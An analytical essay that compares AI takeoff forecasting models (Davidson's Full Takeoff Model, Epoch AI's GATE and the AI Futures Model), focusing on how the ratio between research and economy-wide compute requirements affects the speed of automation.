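Lowering the research requirements brings full automation of the goods pool forward by 1.6 years, because AI starts helping with research sooner. Raising the goods requirements instead delays it by 0.2 years. Research is unchanged, and AI can still do all of it after 5.05 years. The goods takeoff is shorter only because it starts 1.4 years later but ends just 0.2 years later.

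A forecast that a larger k makes takeoff faster therefore says nothing about when AGI arrives unless it also says which pool has moved.

### Davidson's toy model

With k at 1, the example is nearly identical to a toy model in another footnote of the Open Philanthropy summary. Davidson represents the effective FLOP gap as a line from x = 1 to x = 0. Without automation, progress moves along the line at 1 unit a second, so the last fraction f of the line takes f seconds. With automation, the speed is 1/x, which starts at 1 and rises as x shrinks, so the last fraction f takes f²/2 seconds. Automation therefore makes it 2/f times as fast. Takeoff from 20% to 100% is the last 0.8 of the line, so the speed-up is 2 ÷ 0.8, or 2.5.

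In the worked example, x is the share of research left to people when k is 1. The full line covers the 5 OOMs from 1e31 to 1e36, and one second represents 10 years. The last 0.8 of the line takes 8 years without automation and 3.2 years with it, so automation again speeds it up by a factor of 2.5. The cap on the speed-up adds the remaining 0.05 years.

Davidson finds it striking that the full simulation also gives a speed-up of about 2.5. The agreement weakly supports the toy model, which omits machinery, diminishing returns and a budget for chips. The full model includes all three, and their effects presumably offset one another at the best-guess values, but might not at other values.

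The toy model also has only one pool, and adding a second exposes a problem. With k at 10, people's share of research reaches zero when AI can automate 80% of the goods pool. A speed of 1/x would then be infinite, so the last 20% would take no time. Without the cap, goods takeoff would last 1.8 years at k = 10 and 0.8 years at k = 100. The cap raises these figures to 2.05 and 1.25 years, so it matters more as k increases.

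### What the example leaves out

The speed-up formula uses the smallest gain from automation that the Full Takeoff Model allows, which makes takeoff too slow. With unlimited AI work on automated tasks, the gain would be the cube of that minimum at Davidson's best guess for bottlenecks. With this larger gain and the cap still at 10, goods takeoff lasts 1.37 years at k = 1 and 0.87 years at k = 10.

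Shortages of equipment and of chips for running experiments have the opposite effect. Only the cap accounts for them, and a cap of 10 may be too high. With a cap of 5, the two figures become 3.4 and 2.4 years.

In the formula, automating research also speeds up growth in spending on compute, although it directly improves only algorithms and chips. Davidson's estimates imply that spending contributes roughly 0.2 of the 0.5 OOMs a year. Over the 8 years, raising the fraction of chips used in the largest run contributes 1 OOM, and 22% annual growth in world spending on chips contributes about 0.8. If research automation accelerates only the other 0.3 OOMs a year, goods takeoff lasts about 4 years at k = 1 and 2.8 years at k = 10.

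| Version of the example | Goods takeoff at k = 1 | Goods takeoff at k = 10 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.25 years | 2.05 years | 37% |
| Unlimited AI work on automated tasks | 1.37 years | 0.87 years | 36% |
| Speed-up capped at 5 | 3.40 years | 2.40 years | 29% |
| No speed-up in spending | 4.05 years | 2.77 years | 32% |

Takeoff length varies by a factor of three across these versions, but a k of 10 shortens it by roughly a third in each. The proportional effect of k seems more robust than any of the estimates in years.

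The example also omits the feedback from the goods pool to spending. Including it would shorten takeoff, though probably not by much at first. If 20% automation adds about 10 percentage points to the growth of spending, as estimated earlier, spending grows only 0.04 OOMs a year faster.

This feedback would also make research takeoff a little slower when k is higher. In the example, when AI can automate 20% of research, it can also automate 20% of the goods pool if k is 1. If k is 10, it can't yet automate any of the goods pool, so there is no extra growth to pay for chips.

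The most serious omission is probably diminishing returns, and leaving them out makes the example's takeoff too fast. Under the formula, doubling research effort permanently doubles the pace of progress. In the full model, the benefit of a one-off increase fades as cumulative research catches up. Suppose software research effort has long been growing at 25% a year, and then AI suddenly doubles it, after which it resumes growing at 25%. The pace of software progress doubles at first, but after two years it is only about 1.4 times what it would have been, and after four years about 1.2 times. Davidson warns that the simple speed-up calculation is roughly right for a very narrow effective FLOP gap but may greatly overestimate progress across a wide one.

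Diminishing returns would probably reduce the effect of k as well. A k of 10 saves time by replacing a slow OOM at the start of goods takeoff with a fast one at the end. If later OOMs are harder to gain, the one at the end takes longer than 0.2 years, so the replacement saves less time. The reduction of about a third is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, unless the abundance of AI once it can do all research outweighs the extra difficulty.

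## How much the ratio changed the 2023 projections

The Full Takeoff Model is more complete than the worked example, so its results are a better guide to how much an advantage for research matters. Davidson ran the Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 random runs and also changed one input at a time to see which ones affect takeoff speed most. He says the possibility that research is easier to automate shortens the median takeoff by about a year, and he ranks the requirement ratio (k) fifth among the parameters.

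### How the random runs work

Each parameter's draws range from its conservative value to its aggressive value, with half on each side of the best guess. Within each half, the draws are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a k between 1 and 2 is as likely as a k between 2 and 4 if both intervals lie in the same half.

For the AGI training requirement, Davidson used Cotra's distribution for transformative AI, shifted up by one order of magnitude. He also cut the probability that training takes more compute than biological evolution did, from 10% to 4%.

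Some parameters tend to move together. Runs with fast growth in software research spending usually also have fast growth in hardware research spending. A high AGI requirement tends to go with a wide effective FLOP gap, because if AGI needs a kind of training that uses a very large amount of compute, training that uses less is more likely to be enough for the first 20% of tasks. A high requirement also tends to go with slower growth in investment, since spending starts from a higher base. Davidson suspects that he made the correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extreme results. None of the correlations he calls most important involves k.

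### How the model's starting point limits the ratio

The analysis replaces any draw in which AI automation already exceeds 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. It keeps the AGI requirement and redraws the other parameters, because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution to account for transformative AI not seeming close.

The effect of this rule on k depends on the curve that links effective compute to automation. The model's code sets a few points on the curve and joins them with straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Measured in OOMs, the 0% point is one and a half effective FLOP gaps below the AGI requirement, the 20% point is one gap below it, and the 50% point is four sevenths of a gap below it. Davidson's best guesses of 1e36 FLOP for AGI and 4 OOMs for the gap give the following requirements.

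| Share of tasks AI can perform | Goods pool | Research pool if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1e30 | 1e29 |
| 5% | 3.7e30 | 3.7e29 |
| 10% | 1.4e31 | 1.4e30 |
| 20% | 1e32 | 1e31 |
| 50% | 5.2e33 | 5.2e32 |
| 100% | 1e36 | 1e35 |

Davidson estimates that the largest training run up to that point used about 3e24 FLOP. With the inputs in the table, k would have to exceed a million for a run of that size to be able to automate 5% of research, so the rule hardly limits k.

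The rule limits k much more when AGI is easier to train. Suppose AGI requires only 1e30 FLOP. Ignoring improvements in algorithms since 2020, the curve in the code implies these limits:

| Effective FLOP gap | Largest k that passes the rule |
|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | about 640 |
| 3 OOMs | about 28 |
| 3.5 OOMs | about 6 |
| 4 OOMs | none |

With a gap of 4 OOMs, the draw fails even if k is 1, because AI could already automate more than 1% of the goods pool. With narrower gaps, the condition on research sets the limit.

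Surviving draws with a large k therefore tend to have a narrow gap or a high AGI requirement. Davidson reports that redrawing reduces the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. Some of that reduction probably comes from k, because a draw with a wide gap is more likely to fail when research is much easier to automate.

### Takeoff speed in each pool

Davidson reports takeoff separately for AI research and for the wider economy. He also repeats the analysis with lower AGI requirements, with a median of about 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36. The table gives the number of years from 20% to 100% automation.

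| Percentile | Goods pool | Research pool | Goods pool, lower AGI requirements | Research pool, lower AGI requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| 99% | 28 | 30.7 | 20 | 24.2 |

The figures cover only runs in which AI can automate the whole economy by 2100. In the main analysis, this excludes 10% to 20% of runs. Takeoff tends to be slower when AGI is harder to develop, so the excluded runs would probably have had slow takeoffs, and including them would raise the upper percentiles.

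As in the worked example, research takeoff is longer because it includes slow years before goods takeoff begins. The difference between the columns doesn't mean research is harder to automate.

The medians of 2.9 and 4.3 years may come from different runs, so the 1.4-year difference between them isn't necessarily how much longer research takes in a typical run. Suppose three runs had goods takeoffs of 1, 3 and 8 years and research takeoffs of 5, 3.5 and 8.5 years respectively. The medians would be 3 and 5 years, which differ by 2 years, but research would take only half a year longer in two of the runs and 4 years longer in the other. Davidson gives a similar warning about another table, which lists median growth rates for hardware, software and world output.

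That table also shows when research speeds up. Ten years before AI can automate the whole economy, software efficiency doubles every 2.9 years in the median case. The doubling time falls to 2.4 years at five years before full automation, 1.2 years at two years before, and 0.2 years at one year before. Since the median goods takeoff lasts 2.9 years, most of the acceleration in a typical run seems to come after goods takeoff begins. In the model, AI can transform its own research long before it can do much other work, but this does not appear to be typical.

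Such cases matter more among the fastest takeoffs. Davidson gives two main reasons why some takeoffs last less than a year. One is a small gap combined with plenty of room to use a larger fraction of the world's chips for training. The other is that AI may already have automated much of AI research when it begins to cross the gap.

Lower AGI requirements shorten the median goods takeoff by 41% but the median research takeoff by only 14%. This is probably partly because low requirements go with narrow gaps. The 1-OOM lead from a k of 10 is a quarter of a 4-OOM gap but half of a 2-OOM gap. With a narrow gap, research may therefore be almost fully automated before goods takeoff begins.

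The fastest research takeoffs get slightly longer when AGI is easier to train, lasting 1.7 years instead of 1.6 at the 10th percentile. One possible cause is a shortage of chips. Davidson notes that if AGI takes less than 1e28 FLOP to train, it could arrive before there is enough compute to run the many copies needed to speed up research.

Davidson's personal estimates differ somewhat from the simulation's. His medians are 3 years for goods and 5 years for research, his 10th percentiles are 0.3 years and 1 year, and his 90th percentiles are 20 and 25 years. He allows for delays that the model omits, but also gives more weight to takeoffs of less than a year, because a sudden jump in capability could carry AI across even a wide gap.

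### The effect on the median

Davidson breaks down his estimate of goods takeoff in stages:

| Version of the model | Goods takeoff |
|---|---|
| Best-guess inputs, with no automation by AI | about 12 years |
| Best-guess inputs, with automation | about 5 years |
| Random runs, after the median gap narrows to 3.3 OOMs | about 4 years |
| Random runs, also allowing for easier research | about 3 years |

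Automation shortens the projected time by 7 years, while the possibility that research is easier to automate than other work shortens it by about 1. This agrees with the worked example, where automating research at all shortened takeoff far more than raising k did.

The one-year saving is rounded. The final median is 2.9 years, and "about 4" could mean anything from 3.5 to 4.5, so the reduction could be between 17% and 36%. In the worked example, a constant k of 3.2 reduced takeoff by 20% and a k of 10 reduced it by 37%. The Monte Carlo result averages over many values of k, some at or near 1, so it does not show the effect of any particular value.

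The order of the stages also matters. Davidson attributes the fall from 5 years to 4 to the narrower gap and the fall from 4 to 3 to easier research. If large values of k cause some wide gaps to fail the starting conditions, easier research also contributes to the narrower gap, and its total effect on the median could be more than a year.

The median also depends on the version of the model. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median date for full automation of 2045, compared with 2.9 years and 2043 in Davidson's summary. The 0.7-year difference in takeoff is equal to most of the effect that Davidson credits to easier research.

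### How the ratio ranks among the parameters

The second analysis moves one parameter from its conservative to its aggressive value and holds all the others at their best guesses. In its instructions for the code, Epoch AI explains that the program ranks parameters by the resulting difference in takeoff length. Davidson considers these the most important for takeoff speed, in descending order:

1. The training requirement for AGI.
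2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel. Ten researchers make less than ten times as much progress as one, because they duplicate work and have to wait for one another.
4. The returns to software research.
5. The requirement ratio, k.
6. The extent to which tasks that AI cannot yet do hold up the rest of research.
7. The extent to which extra thinking time can replace a larger training run.

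The top two parameters determine how much effective compute AI development has to add during takeoff, and the next two determine how much progress comes from additional research effort. It makes sense that k ranks below them, since k mainly changes when AI starts contributing to research.

A parameter's rank depends partly on how uncertain Davidson is about it. The gap ranks high partly because he varies it from about 1 to 8 OOMs. If he had considered a much wider range for k, it might have ranked higher without any change to the model. The summary gives only the order, so it does not show whether k's effect is much smaller than that of the returns to software or nearly as large.

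A parameter's rank also depends on how takeoff is measured. Davidson's full analysis uses several measures of takeoff speed, and Epoch AI says the program ranks parameters by a "complex definition" of takeoff length. The worked example suggests that k would probably rank much lower for takeoff in the research pool alone.

Epoch AI describes the published test as a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Testing parameters one at a time can't detect interactions between them. The next table uses the worked example from the previous section to show how large these interactions might be. It varies the gap and, in the last row, adds a penalty for parallel research, under which doubling research effort makes progress only 1.4 times as fast.

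| Version of the worked example | Goods takeoff at k = 1 | Goods takeoff at k = 10 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 2 OOMs | 1.6 years | 0.6 years | 62% |
| Gap of 4 OOMs | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 37% |
| Gap of 8 OOMs | 6.5 years | 5.2 years | 20% |
| Gap of 4 OOMs, with a penalty for parallel research | 4.9 years | 3.8 years | 21% |

A k of 10 cuts 1.0 to 1.3 years in every row, but the proportional reduction varies by a factor of three. The proportional reduction looked stable in the earlier variations of the example because they all kept the gap at 4 OOMs.

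Davidson's one-at-a-time test measures the effect of k at the best-guess gap of 4 OOMs. Someone who thinks AGI will be much easier to train should also expect a narrower gap, and in that case k should make a larger proportional difference than the ranking suggests. The Monte Carlo analysis includes such combinations, but it varies everything at once, so its overall results do not show which combinations are responsible for them.

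### Objections to the model's assumptions

One objection is that the code uses a single number, the effective FLOP gap, to set both the distance from 20% to 100% automation and the spacing of tasks below 20%. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than expected, but gives no reason to change the estimates for 20% automation or for easier tasks. The AGI requirement rises to 1e39 FLOP and the gap to 7 orders of magnitude, while the requirement for 20% automation stays at 1e32 FLOP. In the code, however, the requirement for 5% automation falls from 3.7e30 to 3.2e29 FLOP, so investors wake up to AI's potential about two and a half years earlier.

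Davidson defends the link by arguing that if tasks lie close together above the 20% point, they probably also lie close together below it. This is a reasonable default, but it will mislead when something specific makes the last tasks hard, such as a need for training on months-long projects. Takeoff in this example lengthens from about 8.6 years to 11 when the code is changed so that the points below 20% no longer depend on the gap and the 50% point is harder to reach. That increase is larger than the one-year effect attributed to k, although it occurs at an unusually wide gap.

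The exact curve matters less near the best-guess inputs. With the code's curve, takeoff in the worked example takes 3.4 years at k = 1 and 2.2 years at k = 10, a reduction of 36% instead of 37%. The choice of curve does change the k implied by Davidson's illustration, in which AI has automated 40% of research when it can automate 20% of the economy. The implied k is about 14 on the code's curve, compared with 10 on the evenly spread curve.

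A broader objection is that changing one parameter in a model does not show what would happen if the corresponding fact about the world were different. Davidson's conclusion that a wider gap brings AGI sooner, for example, assumes that nothing else changes. But whatever makes the gap wide might also tighten research bottlenecks and prevent extra thinking time from replacing training. Changing all three inputs in this way can produce a slower takeoff and a later AGI.

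The same problem affects conclusions about k. AI's abilities are uneven, so it may do well at programming and badly at many other jobs. This is a reason to expect both a large k and a wide gap. If the two go together, k will tend to be large where its proportional effect is smallest. The main correlations in the Monte Carlo analysis do not include this one, so the analysis may overstate how much a large k shortens takeoff.

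### Re-runs with newer inputs

Some of Davidson's inputs soon became outdated. By the end of 2024, Epoch AI's estimates implied that the effective compute of the largest training runs was growing about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold under the original settings. Much of the difference came from faster growth in training budgets and from algorithms that became about three times as efficient each year.

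A re-run from early 2025 uses these growth rates and lowers the AGI requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP. The lower figure comes from assuming that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research and had about 1e27 FLOP of effective compute.

| Inputs | AI can automate the whole economy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower AGI requirement only | 2032 |
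| Both changes | late 2028 |

The time from "wake-up", when AI can automate 6% of the goods pool, to full automation shrinks from about four years to two or three. This period is longer than takeoff in Davidson's sense because it starts earlier.

The re-run keeps the model's existing value of k, which is not stated. In its results, AI can automate about 20% of research when it can automate 6% of the economy. With a gap of 4 OOMs, those points are about 1.3 OOMs apart on the code's curve, which would imply a k of about 20. The true value may be lower, because in the model extra thinking time can also replace some training, and research has far more compute per worker. Even so, research's lead over the wider economy suggests that it has some advantage in the best-guess run, which is evidence against k being 1 there.

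A given k saves less time when growth is faster. At Davidson's average of 0.5 OOMs a year without help from AI, a lead of 1 OOM equals two years. At twelvefold annual growth, it equals about 11 months. Using the faster rate throughout the worked example shortens goods takeoff to 1.5 years at k = 1 and about 0.95 years at k = 10. Raising k from 1 to 10 still shortens takeoff by 37%, but the time saved falls from 1.2 years to about 0.55.

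The re-run also appears to mix up the two pools. Its starting estimate of 2.5% is a share of AI research, but it derives an AGI requirement for the whole economy, apparently without adjusting for k. If the goods pool requires ten times as much effective compute as research, the same evidence implies an AGI requirement of 2e33 FLOP. At twelvefold annual growth and without further help from AI, reaching it would take about 11 months longer.

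## GATE, a model built around economy-wide automation

The Full Takeoff Model needs a requirement ratio (k) because it divides cognitive work into two pools. Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model; Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), has a single pool of tasks for the whole economy. GATE keeps Davidson's link between effective compute and automation, but replaces his assumed rates of investment growth with an imaginary planner who knows in advance how automation will unfold and chooses how much to invest.

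### Compute and investment

The simulation starts in 2025 and runs in one-year steps. Each year the planner divides world output, initially $110 trillion, among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research. It also divides the world's effective compute between training AI and running it. The planner aims to maximise a typical household's wellbeing over its whole future, discounted at 5% a year.

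Under the default settings, chips cost more when they are bought quickly. Adding half the existing stock in one year costs 3.75 times the normal price of those chips, and adding as much as the whole stock costs ten times. The higher prices represent shortages of factories and specialised equipment. About 30% of the stock wears out each year.

Research makes chips and algorithms more efficient. The equation has the same form for both, and for software it is:

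growth rate of software efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is software efficiency, I is annual spending on software research, and the constant θ sets the starting growth rate at 70% a year. φ determines how much harder progress becomes as software improves, and λ determines how strongly progress responds to spending. Another factor slows growth to zero as software approaches a ceiling of 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency.

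The default λ is only 0.14, so doubling the budget speeds up research by 10%. Erdil and colleagues start with an estimate of 0.4 for the effect of extra human work on the chess program Stockfish. They multiply it by 0.35 because research work rises less than proportionally with spending. Their default φ is 0.32. If spending stayed constant, software growth would fall from 70% a year to about 8% by the time algorithms were 100 times as efficient as in 2025.

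Dividing λ by φ gives the returns to research (r), which are 0.44 for software with these values. Epoch AI's documentation instead lists 1.25, the same figure as Davidson's. The two values are compatible if 1.25 refers to research work and 0.44 to research spending, since 0.4 ÷ 0.32 is 1.25. Far from the ceiling, if spending grows 10% a year, software eventually grows 4.4% a year with the lower value and 12.5% with the higher one.

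In GATE, as in the Full Takeoff Model, better algorithms take effect sooner than better chips. The economist Ben Golub praises this feature in his review for Epoch AI.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

GATE treats training as one continuous run that grows each year. The model then adjusts the run's effective compute upwards, because AI can do harder tasks when it has more time to think. If C is the adjusted figure, the share of tasks AI can automate is:

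f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [Δ − log10(T ÷ C)] ÷ Δ

T is the effective compute needed to automate everything, and f₀ is the share automated at the start. Δ is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) between the point where the share begins to rise and full automation. Below that range the share stays at f₀, and above it the share is 100%.

By default, T is 10^36.5 FLOP and f₀ is 10%. Users set Δ as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and T. Erdil and colleagues put that training run at 5e25 FLOP, so the distance is 10.8 OOMs. The default fraction is 0.55 (though 0.52 appears in one place in the paper), which makes Δ about 5.9 OOMs.

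Under the defaults, AI can use up to 100,000 times the minimum compute when it runs, and every 2 OOMs of extra running compute replace 1 OOM of training. The adjustment can therefore multiply the training run by up to about 316. The formula implies these requirements:

| Share of tasks AI can automate | Adjusted effective compute (C) | Training run needed with maximum thinking time |
|---|---|---|
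| 10%, where the share starts to rise | 3.6e30 | 1.1e28 |
| 20% | 1.7e31 | 5.2e28 |
| 50% | 1.6e33 | 5.0e30 |
| 100% | 3.2e36 | 1.0e34 |

Going from 20% to 100% takes 5.3 OOMs, compared with Davidson's best guess of 4. But the two gaps cover different work, because GATE's tasks include physical as well as cognitive labour. The 10% starting share also partly reflects automation between 1987 and 2017.

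The units also differ, because software efficiency is set to 1 in 2025 in GATE but in 2020 in Davidson's model. Erdil and colleagues take T from Cotra's work, which used 2020 algorithms, apparently without converting it to 2025 algorithms. At GATE's default rate of software progress, efficiency rises by a factor of about 13 in five years, so GATE's requirement for full automation is roughly 1 OOM higher than it appears when compared directly with Davidson's.

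AI that can do a task may still be too expensive to use. Matching one worker for a year takes at least 1e15 FLOP for the easiest task and at least 1e24 for the hardest. Thinking time adds to this. AI can do a task that requires ten times the training compute of the largest run so far, but only by using 100 times the minimum compute to run. When AI first becomes able to do the hardest task, one digital worker uses 1e29 FLOP a year, ten times the compute available in GATE for running all the world's AI in 2025.

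### The wider economy

GATE combines work on all tasks with capital to calculate world output. With the default settings, and leaving out a constant, the formula is:

output = (combined work on all tasks)^0.65 × capital^0.35

GATE adds human and AI labor together on automated tasks, then combines the tasks with the same kind of formula as the Full Takeoff Model. Its bottlenecks are slightly tighter than Davidson's (a ρ of −0.65 instead of −0.5). With a fixed capital stock, if AI did unlimited work on half of all tasks and people moved to the other half, output would rise only about threefold. By default, people whose tasks AI takes over switch to other tasks immediately, but users can choose the opposite extreme, in which those people never find another task.

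Total factor productivity never changes in GATE. Growth comes from more people, more AI workers and more capital, and inventions outside AI don't contribute to it.

### AI research as spending

Money is the only input to AI research in GATE. Research has no tasks of its own and does not draw on the economy's tasks, so the model has no parameter for k.

In GATE, AI helps research only by making the world richer, which lets the planner spend more on research. This differs from setting k to 1, which would still let AI take over research tasks.

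A bigger budget can replace a modest amount of research automation, but not the large speed-ups that other models produce when AI takes over nearly all research. With a λ of 0.14, matching the 1.8-fold speed-up that Davidson expects from 40% automation would require about 67 times as much spending on software research. The budget would rise from GATE's starting value of $5 billion a year to roughly $330 billion, which is only 0.3% of world output. A tenfold speed-up, the cap in the earlier worked example, would cost hundreds of times world output.

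Raising λ is the closest a user can come to adding automated research. If AI could supply research labour in any quantity, a larger budget would mostly buy more work, and λ might be nearer 0.4. A tenfold speed-up would then cost about $1.6 trillion a year. But λ is fixed throughout the simulation, so the planner could buy that speed-up in 2025, before AI could do the work.

Neither of the paper's two optional extensions lets AI do research. One makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research, as private firms might when competitors can copy their ideas. The other makes the planner unsure whether AI will ever be able to do every task. Both tend to reduce investment.

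GATE therefore cannot show what happens if AI automates research first. Epoch AI takes no position on the order of the tasks, so a user could assume that research tasks are among the easiest to automate. But GATE's starting budgets for hardware and software research total about 0.1% of world output. On that measure, automating all AI research would raise the automated share of the economy by at most 0.1 percentage points and barely change the pace of AI progress. In the Full Takeoff Model, automating all AI research would transform that pace.

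The model is more useful for asking how far investment could advance automation without AI helping with research. According to Epoch AI, the most influential inputs are the requirement for full automation, the gap and the returns to research. All three also rank among Davidson's four most important parameters.

### The baseline results

Epoch AI's release post, also titled *GATE* (2025), describes what happens in the simulations:

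| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of world output that goes to AI development at the start, with default settings | 20%, or nearly $20 trillion a year |
| Investment in the world's supply of compute | can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time |
| Enough effective compute to automate most tasks | within two decades, even with modest returns to research |
| Economic growth during automation | 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year |

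The last row implies growth of roughly 6% to 60% a year. Growth rises as automation proceeds, and most of the gains come over about a decade. The sceptical podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* highlights a more startling figure of 23% world growth in 2027 from the default scenario.

Epoch AI calls the immediate 20% share unrealistic and advises against reading the results as precise predictions. It attributes such results partly to the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without extra equipment such as robots. The planner's foresight also matters, because certainty that full automation will come makes heavy investment worthwhile long before AI earns much money. About a year after the release, Epoch AI described GATE as having over forty parameters and extensions that can make the simulation especially unstable.

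GATE's broad lessons may be more reliable than its numerical results. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on GATE, conclude that AI could accelerate growth more easily than expected and that much larger investments in AI would be justified. These conclusions don't depend on the exact year in which growth takes off, but they do depend on AI eventually being able to do nearly all work.

### Why the takeoff times are hard to compare

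In Davidson's model, even after investors recognize AI's potential, world spending on chips takes nearly two decades to grow fiftyfold at his assumed growth rate. GATE's planner instead begins a build-up of that size immediately, while the automated share of tasks is still at its starting level.

Early investment should bring full automation forward, but it could make takeoff either longer or shorter. In Davidson's model, some of the growth in effective compute during takeoff can come from spending rising to match AI's potential. If GATE's planner has already made spending very high by the 20% point, it has less room to rise, and effective compute might grow more slowly during takeoff. But a booming economy also gives the planner much more to invest.

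GATE's economic gains arrive over a decade, which is close to the 12 years that Davidson's best-guess takeoff lasts when AI does none of the work. This is weak evidence that the models agree, since GATE has a wider gap, far more investment and a different list of tasks. The two periods also measure different things, economic gains in GATE and what AI could automate in Davidson's model.

GATE is also poorly suited to measuring a short takeoff. It advances in steps of a year, so Davidson's median takeoff of 2.9 years would span only about three steps. Takeoff ends at full automation, and Epoch AI warns that the model probably makes poor predictions near that point and afterwards. One reason is that training is valuable in GATE mainly because it automates more tasks, so training stops once no tasks are left to automate.

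### The case for leaving research out

Erdil and colleagues give mostly practical reasons for their choices. Measuring AI research in dollars saves them from tracking human and AI researchers separately. They argue that this measure suits a future in which research relies less on people. Users who expect human researchers to remain a bottleneck can, they say, lower λ. They use a single planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies will compete.

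They left out research in other fields for a mathematical reason. If AI also increased general productivity, growth would often become so fast that future consumption had no upper limit, and the planner's problem would be very hard to solve. Preventing this would probably require limits on energy, heat and raw materials. They concede that omitting this research may make GATE's estimate of AI's economic effects "excessively conservative". The design also fits the view of some Epoch researchers that automating the wider economy will matter more than automating research.

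GATE cannot test that view because it rules out the alternative by assumption. If Davidson is even roughly right about how much automated research shortens takeoff, GATE leaves out the main reason to expect a fast takeoff. That omission would make its dates too late, but its planner's foresight and enormous early spending push them earlier, and the published results don't show which error is larger. A better test would give research its own tasks in GATE, keep the planner, and compare runs with k = 1 and k = 10.

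## Models that follow only the automation of AI research

GATE models the wider economy but leaves out AI's part in research. Other forecasters model the work inside an AI company and leave out the goods pool, so their models contain no requirement ratio (k). To forecast anything about other work, they still have to assume how far its automation lags behind that of research.

### The milestones of the AI Futures Model

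The most detailed of these models appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and others built it at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The model does not track a percentage of all cognitive tasks. It dates five milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace all the programmers at a leading AI company |
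| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Replace all the company's researchers, with judgement as good as the best one's |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

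The first three milestones concern AI research, and the last two cover all cognitive work. TED-AI, the milestone closest to Davidson's AGI, must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. Davidson's AGI must be able to automate roughly 100% of cognitive tasks, with a year to reorganise.

The definitions also limit an AC to 5% of the company's compute and a SAR to 1% for choosing and interpreting experiments.

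### How effective compute determines coding automation

In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. To place the curve, the modellers need the effective compute at which an automated coder (AC) arrives. They first estimated it from time horizons measured by the research organisation METR. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of coding task, measured by how long a human takes, that it completes 80% of the time. The modellers work out how horizons have grown with effective compute and extend that trend to a horizon they consider long enough for an AC.

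They disagree widely about how long that is. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median requirement was one year of human work and Lifland's was 125 years. In comments for the AI Futures Project, Lifland shows how this difference affects the forecast. Kokotajlo's settings give an AC in June 2028. Changing the current doubling time for horizons from 4 months to 4.5 moves the date to October 2028, and then raising the requirement to 125 years moves it to December 2029. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, the higher requirement would add 31 months. It adds only 14 because, in the model, horizons can grow faster than exponentially and AI can speed up research.

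The assumption of faster-than-exponential growth has a large effect. With Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, assuming exponential growth instead delayed the AC by five years, to 2034.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to place the curve. They prefer the one based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 when the AC arrives. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. If current uplift were 1.04, roughly his lower bound, reaching the AC would take about 45 months.

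The evidence for current uplift is poor. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks those figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

The other new method uses the leading AI developer's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmark scores. The modellers extend this relationship and guess what revenue will be when an AC arrives. That guess includes an assumption about the order of automation, because high revenue would suggest that AI was already doing much of the wider economy's work, and low revenue that coding was well ahead.

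All three methods give similar dates for the AC. The AI Futures Project finds this somewhat encouraging but acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

### Research taste

Automated coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, but someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running. The model calls this skill research taste. It includes setting research directions and learning from results as well as choosing experiments. The central equation is:

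growth rate of software efficiency = S^(−β) × research taste × experiment throughput

S is software efficiency, and β determines how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Experiment throughput combines coding work with the compute available for experiments. Extra coders have diminishing returns, so a hundred times as many do only about ten times as much coding work. Coding tasks also bottleneck each other more than in Davidson's model (ρ is −2 instead of −0.5). When AI has automated half the tasks, unlimited AI work raises coding output at most 2.8-fold, compared with eightfold under Davidson's best guess for ρ.

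Because compute limits experiments, further improvements in coding eventually matter little. Taste, or skill at choosing experiments, doesn't face this limit because better choices get more from the same chips. In the original version, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and one at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses.

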